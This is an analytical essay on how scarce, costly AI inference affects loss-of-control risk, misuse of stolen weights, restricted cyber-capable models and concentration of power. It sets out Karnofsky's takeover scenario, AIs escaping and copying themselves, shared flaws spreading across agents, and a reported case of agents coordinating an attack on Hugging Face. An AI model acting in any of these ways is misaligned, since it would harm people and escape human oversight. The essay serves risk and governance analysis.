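Faster AI research can lead to loss of control because it gives people less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. Other ways of losing control depend on how many copies of a model are running and how capable each copy is. The best-known argument about the number of copies comes from Holden Karnofsky, who also made one of the early estimates of how many a developer could run.

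### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Many writers who worry about AI taking over, including Bostrom, imagine a system far more intelligent than any person. Karnofsky's 2022 post on Cold Takes argued that AIs no more intelligent than people could also defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He meant this literally: the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He set aside why they might want to and asked only whether they could. His argument has six premises:

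1. A developer builds an AI that can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Training the AI takes so much more computing power than running it that the developer can soon run several hundred million copies.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so their number grows into the billions.
4. The copies have goals that conflict with human control, and they work together.
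5. They acquire computers and property that people can't shut down.
6. A group with human skills, its own resources and about as many members as humanity can defeat humanity.

Several hundred million copies would be over 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

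He didn't think competition between AI companies would protect people, because rival companies' AIs might side with each other. He expected some warning signs, but pointed out that revolutions have them too and can still break out quickly once people see a chance to act together.

### Which premises fail with thousands of copies

Karnofsky's premise that there would be hundreds of millions of copies fails if AI workers are scarce. If each task took a hundred times more inference, the chips OpenAI used for running models in 2025 would support 24,000 to 240,000 workers. The higher figure is roughly a tenth of the number of people in the US armed forces. All the AI chips in the world could run only 1 to 10 million such workers, so even an AI that took over every data centre would have far fewer copies than Karnofsky assumes.

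High running costs also make it harder for a population of AI workers to grow into the billions. An AI worker that costs more to run than a human specialist can't earn enough from the specialist's job to pay for its own chips, let alone for more copies. If it costs ten times the human wage, it loses 90 cents of every dollar it spends. It could still profit from jobs worth far more than a specialist's wage, such as finding a new trading strategy, but those are rare. However, the evidence on prices suggests that AI will cost less than people for most professional work from the start. A small population of AI workers could then pay for its own growth, as long as there were chips to rent.

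Scarcity does not weaken the premise that AI workers could have the wrong goals, because a model can have them whether it runs as a thousand copies or a million. METR (2026) reported in June that agents routinely overreached to complete hard tasks, but that, outside artificial scenarios, it knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The final premise also fails, because humans would far outnumber a few thousand AIs with ordinary human skills. The AIs would need some other advantage, such as greater ability or control of important machinery.

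### Criticism of the scenario

One critic who examined the post in detail doubted that a developer could put hundreds of millions of new workers to use within a year. A manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy before most of them could do useful work. New products also take time because they need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. The critic expected the developer's lead over its rivals to last only six months to two years.

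The same critic thought Karnofsky had left out international politics. At 2021 prices, a training run of the size Karnofsky assumed would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Governments would probably pay for much of that, and they would want the AIs for military work and for securing resources. They would also protect the AIs from spies and missiles by keeping them in fortified sites with their own power supply. People might therefore build the safe base that Karnofsky thought the AIs would have to acquire for themselves.

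This makes the scenario more plausible in one respect, whether there are few copies or many. The critic found Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and thought it didn't need such large numbers. The number of copies may therefore be the least important part of the argument, so scarcity may not keep people safe.

Researchers also dispute the premise that the copies will work together. Some expect cooperation to be easy because copies of one model are so alike that each can predict what the others will do. Others reply that humans are very alike too and still fail to reach agreements. Even identical AIs can have conflicting goals. If each aims to keep itself running, they would compete for the same chips. Copies that keep learning after release may also become less alike. I find neither side's case decisive. Scarcity might give copies more reason to compete, but it doesn't settle whether they would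 cooperate.

### When a few capable minds are more dangerous than many ordinary ones

*Superintelligence 5*, another part of the reading group's guide, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguished in his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at work that they can divide and do in parallel. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

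Karnofsky's population is powerful because it is collective. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, uses Bostrom's definition of the term, which requires a group to vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many general fields. Ten thousand human-level copies would probably not qualify, since large companies already have more staff than that.

Reasoning for longer improves the quality of an AI's work, but it means running fewer copies, each working much more slowly. Those copies may solve problems that no number of cheaper ones could, just as an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades.

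The guide compares the forms by the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. Groups also spend time communicating. They benefit from varied knowledge, but copies of a single model differ less in what they know than people do.

A reader of the guide argued from the history of science that having more researchers adds very little to progress. By this reader's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, which would mean total progress stayed roughly constant. The reader blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries.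 A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the early experiments needed little more than a flake of it and a few wires, but that within years a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers and then destroying the surface they sat on.

If organisation is the problem, AI copies that share what they learn could do much better than human scientists. If the remaining discoveries are just harder, the ability of the AIs matters more than how many there are. The historical count is too rough to decide between these explanations, because a list of famous advances may leave out most of the smaller ones.

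A few very capable instances are more dangerous than many ordinary ones when the harm depends on a hard problem that can't be divided and only needs to be solved once. If the harm requires AI in many places at once, such as to run factories or replace a government's staff, many ordinary copies are more dangerous. Defeating humanity in Karnofsky's sense would probably take both very capable instances and many copies.

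Bostrom also thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. A few brilliant instances might find a much cheaper way to run AI, which would allow many more instances to run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* predicts that expensive inference will reduce the impact of the first human-level models. That seems right for their immediate impact, but it is much less clear for a model that is good enough to make AI workers cheap and plentiful.

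### Independent failures and shared flaws

Suppose each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of a dangerous failure, and no failure makes another more likely. The chance of at least one failure among n copies is:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

The chance of at least one failure is about 1% a day with 1,000 copies and 99.995% with a million, which would have ten failures a day on average. Scarcity helps a lot here, but less than one would expect from the daily figure, because 1,000 copies running for a year have a 97% chance of at least one failure.

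Now suppose all copies share a flaw, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that some event, such as an unusual news item, sets it off in all of them.

| | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures: daily chance of at least one | 1% | 99.995% |
| Copies that fail on a typical day with failures | 1 | 10 |
| Shared flaw: daily chance that it takes effect | 0.1% | 0.1% |
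| Copies that fail when it does | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

When copies fail independently, people can shut down the faulty ones and carry on with the others, nearly all of which still work normally. They can't do this when every copy has the same flaw. Having few copies limits the damage from a shared flaw but hardly changes the chance that it takes effect.

Real flaws are often somewhere in between, because a model may have a weakness that only rare situations expose. Fewer copies take longer to reveal such a weakness. If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per day of meeting such a situation, a million copies reveal the weakness about ten times a day, and 1,000 copies reveal it about once in 100 days. By then the developer may have trained the next model in the same way. Having fewer copies therefore reduces accidents but also gives developers fewer chances to learn from small ones.

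Counting failures per copy is also misleading if the risk comes with each token a model generates. Long reasoning then doesn't reduce the risk, because the same chips generate the same number of tokens whether they run 100 quick workers or one that thinks 100 times as long. A larger model can reduce it, because the chips then generate fewer tokens.

Shared flaws are likely because so few companies can afford to train a leading model. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, which would give them the same weaknesses and biases. Companies also train on overlapping data, and sometimes on text from each other's models, so even rival products may fail in the same ways. Developers do give a model additional training for different jobs, which may change how it behaves in each. That could make some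 flaws less widespread, but I don't expect it to remove a flaw that the original model had.

A failure can also spread from one copy to others. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of networks of up to a million agents, in which a single doctored image could pass harmful instructions from agent to agent until it had affected all of them. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million agents takes 20 steps and reaching 1,000 takes 10, so having a thousandth as many copies only halves the time.

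### What else scarcity changes

When there are fewer AI workers, people can pay more attention to each one. Suppose a developer has 1,000 people who each spend eight hours a day reviewing what its AI workers do. If there are 10,000 AI workers, each gets 48 minutes of human attention a day, compared with 0.3 seconds if there are 100 million. But a worker that uses a hundred times as much inference as GPT-5 generates 80 to 800 million tokens for each human workday, and a person can read perhaps 15,000 tokens in 48 minutes. People would know much more about each job, but they would still see only a tiny part of the reasoning behind it.

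Attention also helps only if people act on it. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it.

When AI workers are scarce, they will do more important jobs on average. Buyers won't use an expensive AI expert to write routine letters when it could do weapons research or design the next AI model. Suppose the most sensitive 1% of jobs carry half of the total danger. If the number of AI workers falls by 99% and the remaining ones all go to those jobs, the danger falls only by half. These numbers are made up, but the danger will fall by a smaller percentage than the number of workers whenever the most valuable jobs are also the most dangerous, which seems likely.

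An AI that escaped its developer's control would also need computers to run on. The table shows how many workers it could run, based on the earlier estimates that a cheap worker needs 0.02 to 0.2 H100s and an expensive one needs 2 to 20.

| Chips available to an escaped AI (H100 equivalents) | Cheap workers | Expensive workers |
|---|---|---|
| 30, about enough to hold one set of weights | 150–1,500 | 2–15 |
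| 10,000 | 50,000–500,000 | 500–5,000 |
| 20 million, all the AI chips in the world | 100 million–1 billion | 1–10 million |

An escaped AI with 30 chips could do as much work as the staff of a medium-sized company if it is cheap to run, but only as much as the staff of a small office if it is expensive. Opinions differ on how many chips such an AI could get. One participant in the debate who takes the danger seriously still thinks the world could deny it access to most of the supply.

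Karnofsky thought a world with few AIs might be even more dangerous. If people deliberately ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the available hardware, he wrote, there would be "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he took from Carl Shulman. A single escaped AI could make many copies of itself and would have little competition for computers.

This is a good argument when people choose to run few copies, but it doesn't apply when chips are scarce. Karnofsky assumed that the hardware to run a huge population of AIs already existed and that people had decided not to use it that way. If copies are few because each needs many chips, an escaped AI faces the same limit as everyone else. However, the shortage may give an AI more of a motive to seek extra resources, since, as the podcast host Robert Wiblin points out, limits on compute can lead a model to do so in order to finish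 its task.

Finally, people depend less on AI when there is little of it. Karnofsky expected companies to use AI throughout the economy, perhaps in large numbers of vehicles, robots and weapons, because it would be profitable. Switching it all off would then be a disaster in itself. A world with 240,000 AI experts could switch them off and still have more than three billion human workers. But the developer would probably make the decision, and it would find switching them off much harder because it might lose its lead over its rivals.

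### A few expensive instances directing many cheap ones

A company will probably have its expensive expert-level instances plan the work and cheaper models carry it out, although the discussion so far has treated the first expert-level AIs as if they worked alone. Suppose 1,000 expensive instances each direct 1,000 cheap ones. If an expensive instance needs ten H100s and a cheap one needs a tenth of an H100, the whole fleet needs 110,000 H100s, less than a quarter of what OpenAI had for running models in October 2025. A company could therefore run about a million AI instances even while expert-level ones are scarce.

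At the failure rate used earlier, ten of the cheap instances fail on an average day, and each spoils its own work. About once every 100 days, one of the expensive instances fails and gives bad instructions to 1,000 cheap ones. Both kinds of failure affect an average of ten cheap instances a day, but people will find it much harder to deal with 1,000 at once.

Instructions can also change as they pass from one model to another. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite how many factual questions it could answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of about 6% each time. Current agents probably lose less information, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and rewriting an article in a new style, such as for teenagers, encourages changes. Still, small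 errors can add up when an instruction passes through several layers, even if every model is trying to follow it.

A group can also do things that none of its members can do alone. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that together gradually shift users' political views, although each was only meant to increase engagement or filter out unwanted posts. They also cite tests in which a person divided the work of writing insecure code between a capable model and a weaker, less restricted one. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Because a person directed the work, the tests don't show that AIs would combine in this way on their own.

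Tests of single agents can't predict these hazards, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, says the hazards could increase as AI systems become more numerous, more autonomous and better at adapting to each other. Scarcity affects only the number of systems, and it may not limit that number if expert-level workers are deployed alongside less capable AI.

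In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that the danger of groups of AI agents having goals of their own was speculative, and they knew of no example among advanced agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated in July 2026 and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a developer short of chips could easily run that many agents.

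Scarcity also makes such groups harder to study. Hammond and colleagues note that experiments with many instances are very expensive. Having 1,000 agents each attempt an eight-hour task costs about $3,200 at the low end of Ord's price range and $2.8 million at the high end. A developer might run this experiment every day at the low price but only a few times at the high one. At the high price, it would therefore know little about large groups of its best model by the time the price fell and customers began to run them.

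The cheap models in a mixed fleet may come from different companies, which would make them less likely to all fail together. But if a developer trains cheap models to imitate its expensive one, they may copy its flaws along with its abilities, and those flaws would then be widespread even while the expensive model is still scarce.

### Which routes to loss of control become narrower

A shortage of chips and a decision to restrict access have quite different effects.

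| Route to loss of control | Chips are short | Access is restricted, but copies are cheap |
|---|---|---|
| AIs overpower people by numbers | Much narrower | Open, if the developer runs many copies itself |
| An AI escapes and copies itself widely | Narrower | Open, and perhaps wider |
| Society can't manage without AI | Narrower | Narrower |
| All copies share a dangerous flaw | As likely, with less damage | As likely; damage depends on how many copies the developer runs |
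| A few very capable instances do great harm | Open | Open |
| Expensive instances misdirect many cheap ones | Open | Open |

A shortage of chips thus gives real protection against Karnofsky's scenario and against an escaped AI that copies itself, but little against a flawed model that a company or government has put in charge of its most important work. I think the flawed model is the more serious danger while copies are scarce, because it can do harm without many copies or an escape.

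The protection is also temporary. If the scarcity lasts one to three years, people have that long to find a dangerous flaw while it exists in only thousands of copies of the AI. If they don't find it, the same flaw will exist in millions of copies once cheaper chips and better algorithms make it possible to run that many.

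## Judging the effect on misuse and theft of models

People who steal a model need chips to run it, just as an escaped AI does. For that reason, Ord concluded in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that expensive inference would reduce the value of stolen weights and the danger of open weights, which anyone can download. That is probably true of a thief who wants to run a model on a huge scale, but many of the worst kinds of misuse need far less computing power.

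### What a thief saves

Ord supposed that developers stop enlarging their training runs and instead use 100 times as much inference on each task. Someone who stole a model would then save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and that cost was already falling about fourfold a year. Running the stolen model as heavily as people run today's leading models would cost much more than the developer had spent on training it.

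The share of computation a thief avoids by stealing a model's weights depends on how much work the thief wants from the model. Training a GPT-4-class model takes about as much computation as generating 30 trillion tokens, which is three times the number of tokens it is trained on. If expert-level work takes 100 times as much inference as GPT-5 uses, one human workday of it takes 80 to 800 million tokens. A thief who wants 1,000 workdays needs at most 3% as much computation as the training run took, so stealing the weights avoids at least 97% of the total for training and running the model. A thief who wants 10,000 workers for a year, or about 2.5 million workdays, needs 7 to 67 times as much computation as the training run took, so the theft avoids only 1.5% to 13% of the total.

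*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the version that the research organisation GovAI published in October, makes the weaker claim that expensive inference would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights and the risks of open ones. Ord also makes an exception for people who want help with a few tasks, such as getting the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, because they don't have to run a model at scale. Inference scaling might even help them, since weaker models could reach the necessary level with enough inference, which gives them more models to choose from. Most of the original argument therefore doesn't apply to catastrophic misuse, because high running costs matter much less to someone planning a single attack than to a business that wants to profit from a stolen model.

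Weights are also valuable to a criminal because the developer can't supervise how they are used. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can monitor them, block dangerous requests and ban them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that developers permanently lose these options once the weights are public. A criminal may therefore want the weights even if the developer's service would be cheaper.

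### What different attackers can afford

At recent H200 rental prices, the 30 or so chips needed to hold a leading model's weights cost about $4,700 a day. If each AI worker needs 2 to 20 chips, those 30 chips produce 1.5 to 15 workdays of expert work a day, at $40 to $390 per hour of that work. If each worker needs only a hundredth as many chips, an hour of expert work costs 40 cents to $4.

The next example uses higher prices, $1,000 and $10, to allow for idle chips and the thief's other costs. It compares a small group with $100,000 to a large organisation with $100 million. The figures in brackets are the years one person would need, working 2,000 hours a year.

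| Budget | At $1,000 per expert hour | At $10 per expert hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 hours (two and a half weeks) | 10,000 hours (5 years) |
| $100 million | 100,000 hours (50 years) | 10 million hours (5,000 years) |

Suppose an attack on one chosen target takes 80 expert hours. It costs $80,000 at the high price, which even the small group can afford. A longer operation of 5,000 hours costs $5 million at the high price and $50,000 at the low one. The large organisation can afford it at either price, but the small group can afford it only at the low price.

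The price matters most for crimes that depend on many small gains. Suppose a fraud takes two expert hours per person targeted, succeeds one time in ten and brings in $500 when it does. An attempt brings in $50 on average, so the fraud is unprofitable at any price above $25 an hour, however rich the criminals are. At $1,000 an hour, each attempt costs $2,000. At $10 an hour, it costs $20, and the small group's $100,000 pays for 5,000 attempts that bring in $250,000. If the group reinvests everything, it will have targeted more than 100,000 people after four rounds.

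A high price also gives some protection against single attacks if the AI often fails. For example, an 80-hour attempt might have a one in ten chance of success. At the high price, the small group can afford only one attempt, which will probably fail. At the low price, it can afford 125 attempts and is almost certain to succeed at least once. The large organisation can afford 1,250 attempts even at the high price.

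| Attacker | Money | Chips | Successes needed | Protection from expensive inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Limited, but grows with success | Rents them | Many for fraud, one for a large ransom | Strong against fraud, weak against ransom |
| Rival company | Plenty | Owns or rents thousands | Steady work for many customers | Strong |
| State | Plenty | Owns thousands, though export rules may limit it | Often one, on a chosen target | Weak |

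Ord's argument is strongest for the rival company, which has to run the model at scale to make money from it. Even so, the company could distil the stolen model into a cheaper one and pay the high price only once. A state with thousands of chips could run hundreds of expensive AI workers, which is enough to spy on selected targets. Attackers can also spread inference over several small data centres. Ord expects this to weaken export controls and rules that make cloud companies check their customers' identities.

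In computer security, AI work already costs far less than $1,000 an hour. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test of a small version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model produced a working attack for $20.40, with eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of a person's attention. AISI ran models on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the older GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, so its ability limited it more than its price did.

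### Models below the legal thresholds

Lawmakers often use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, together with a revenue test for the developer. President Biden's executive order also used 10²⁶, but the US government has rescinded it.

Heavy spending on inference can raise a model's performance past these levels without any change in its training compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. With 10,000 times as much inference, it might perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the Californian threshold. By Ord's rule of thumb, it would need 27 times as much inference to match a model at the EU threshold and about 720 times as much to match one at California's.

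Few people could afford to use 10,000 times the normal amount of inference on every task, but an attacker may have only a few tasks that matter. A task that normally costs 10 cents would then cost $1,000, so a group with $100,000 could pay for 100 of them. Ord suggests that someone might even use 100,000 times the normal amount. A training threshold doesn't cover this extra inference, because the threshold applies to what the developer did before release. The person who later pays for the inference may have no connection with the developer.

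However, Ord acknowledges that a GPT-4-level model might reach a plateau and waste most of a 100,000-fold increase unless researchers first found better ways to use it. GLM-5.2 reached such a plateau in AISI's recent test. It kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled, although each run could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked security skills or the ability to carry out a long plan.

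Ord replies that developers keep finding ways past these plateaus, and cites the o3 demonstration. But o3 was also better trained than the small model in that comparison, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the small model could gain from inference alone. A 10,000-fold increase in inference will probably improve an unregulated model less than Ord's example suggests. The danger is greatest where attackers can check results easily, as in computer security. People looking for information about weapons would find it much harder to tell which of a thousand answers was right.

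Regulators have some ways to close the gap. The EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to account for inference compute, and the AI Office can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. Ord writes that SB 53 doesn't allow a switch to capability-based thresholds. He considers a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, but this would make the rules more complicated. He doesn't recommend abandoning training thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute and can benefit from extra inference.

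### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic chose to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview to protect against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model on 7 April, stated that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic expected this ability to spread soon and wanted defenders to repair important software first. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

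Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million of free use, or about $2 million each on average. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it generated. The free use mattered because expensive inference hinders defenders too. An attacker may need only one flaw, while defenders have to look for all of them, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software.

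Anthropic set no end date. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but hoped to offer models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it began moving members into a programme with three levels of access that security teams can apply to join.

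The project found flaws much faster than people could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were real and serious. At that rate, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws.

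By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counts 97 flaws patched out of 1,596, or about 6%. These were early figures, and Anthropic expected many more patches to follow. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Companies that fix their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws.

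In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised Anthropic for withholding details and found it suspicious that maintainers had patched so little. Anthropic's reason for the secrecy is standard: publishing a flaw before users have installed the patch helps attackers. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results.

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and he may be partly right. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, the security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 slightly outperformed Claude Opus models at detecting one common type of flaw. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found, an eighth of the cost with frontier models. Semgrep's co-founder said that Mythos's real strength was turning a suspected flaw into a working attack, and that no open-weight model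 came close to matching it at this at the time.

Independent tests support this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model completed AISI's 20-hour simulation in six of ten tries. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models construct attacks, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

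### Whether Anthropic was also short of chips

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It was also rationing compute in the spring of 2026, so it may have lacked the chips to offer the model to everyone, and security would have been a convenient explanation.

The evidence mostly supports the stated reason. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #2*, judged the model's price to be about what one would expect for the next level above Opus, so it wasn't unusually expensive. If Anthropic had only been short of chips, it could have raised the price or limited each customer's use. By August, only vetted organisations could use the newer Mythos, which was a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5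 in cyber-defence tests*. If the two versions cost about the same to run, a chip shortage can't explain why the public could use only Fable. A shortage might still have contributed to the decision in April, because Anthropic has obtained more chips since then.

### How quickly open-weight models caught up

The restriction gave defenders a head start of a little under five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. In June, Anthropic had forecast that many other companies would reach the level of Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived less than three months later.

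How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview depends on the test. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, concludes that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On a benchmark of flaws in Google Chrome, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic sells a competing model and has an interest in stressing the dangers of open weights, but other testers also rate GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks.

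Those testers see a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the best closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US standards agency NIST estimates GLM-5.3 is about four months behind leading US systems. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, which, counting back from August, would be shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months with GLM-5.2.

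Five months is short compared with the time repairs take. If open-source maintainers patched 75 serious flaws every six weeks, they would fix about 260 of the estimated 3,900 in that time. Even at ten times that pace, a third of the flaws would remain. A longer restriction would have helped defenders only if they could also repair software faster, and Anthropic cannot stop another company from releasing an equally capable model.

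Some people doubt that the restriction was necessary. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He expected more security incidents but no sudden jump in harm, and pointed out that little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely defends his view, because an attacker has to do much more than find a flaw, but he is less comfortable with the word "fine".

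His comparison also has a weakness, because the limited harm after August may partly be a result of the restriction. By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to repair important software. They would not have had that head start in April. A rise in reported flaws does not prove that attacks have increased, because defenders also use these models to find flaws.

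## Judging the effect on who holds power

A developer that limits access to a model to keep it from criminals also excludes some honest buyers, and a high price excludes anyone who can't pay it. Scarcity therefore favours people who own chips, control access or have a lot of money. But anyone who wants to rule a country also needs soldiers, officials and workers, and a few thousand AI experts can't replace them. So scarcity may make some ways of concentrating power easier and others harder.

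### Who gets the best answers

When chatbots answered straight away, a billionaire and a student with the same cheap subscription got equally good answers. Toby Ord argued that inference scaling ends this equality because users can pay for more computation and get better results. Leicht calls this the end of the "Andy Warhol era" of AI access, after Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coca-Cola than everyone else drinks.

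Extra money increases the amount of AI work much more easily than its quality. By Ord's rule of thumb, spending 100 times as much on a question improves the answer as much as a roughly 25-fold increase in pre-training would. Davidson treated a hundredfold increase in training compute as one generation of GPT models, so a user who spends 100 times as much is about 70% of a generation ahead. That is a large advantage, but others may catch up when the next model comes out. If the user spends the money on more AI workers instead, they get 100 times as many.

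Cheaper AI leaves this division just as unequal. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend on AI, and a campaign group that opposes it has $10,000. The company gets 10,000 times as much expert work at any price. But at $1,000 per expert hour, the group can buy only ten hours. At $10, it can buy 1,000 hours, or half a year of one expert's time, which is enough to go through the company's accounts. The lower price therefore lets the group defend itself, even though the company can now buy the equivalent of 5,000 experts for a year.

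### Leicht's forecast of selective access

Leicht predicted in spring 2026 that frontier AI would become hard to get even for customers who could pay, partly for security reasons. He expects developers to offer a dangerous model to defenders first, then to customers they have checked, and to the public perhaps only when it is no longer the best. Developers also want to stop rivals from training on their models' answers. According to Leicht, this practice, called distillation, partly explains how companies such as DeepSeek stay only six to nine months behind. A developer can't easily earn back its research costs in that time, so he expects stricter identity checks. He also expects developers to avoid keeping weights in countries with poorly protected data centres.

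When an AI company is short of chips, a foreign government can't rely on its country's size to get access, because serving each new customer takes chips. Microsoft wants to be in every market because it can sell one more copy of a program at almost no cost, but an AI company short of chips gains less from a new market. American buyers may also get priority. Supporters of the proposed GAIN Act wanted to give Americans first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks politicians could apply the same idea to tokens.

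He also expects the US government to use its control over access for other purposes, such as winning trade disputes. Intelligence agencies that use secret software flaws for spying have their own reason to delay a release, because they would like to find out first which flaws the new model will expose.

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the people with most to lose live outside the United States. Americans whose jobs disappear can still vote, and their government can tax the AI companies. Citizens of the 193 countries he counts as having no frontier developer have neither protection. He suggests that these countries offer developers cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to their AI. If a company broke the agreement, the country could cut off the power and the company would lose its investment.

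The usual objection is that a model a few months old is good enough for most purposes. Google's advice supports this. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that the company recommends its less advanced Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 4 Carbon for ordinary tasks and most software engineering.

Leicht replies that in fields such as computer security and financial trading, how good an AI needs to be depends on the opponent's AI. He also doubts that cheaper developers can keep up as chips get more expensive, and thinks Chinese companies are giving up on open weights. This second argument looks weak so far, since Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The first is stronger, because armies, spies and large investors compete directly with each other, and an advantage for these users would matter most.

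### Access restrictions in 2026

Several developments in 2026 partly test the forecast. Project Glasswing's first list of members, in April, included no companies or governments from outside the United States. Leicht writes that when Anthropic wanted to add more, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of compute. By late May, a few US firms had been using the most capable model for about two months. They reportedly used it only to protect themselves, although some media reports suggested that the US National Security Agency might already be using it for attacks.

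That head start ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners.

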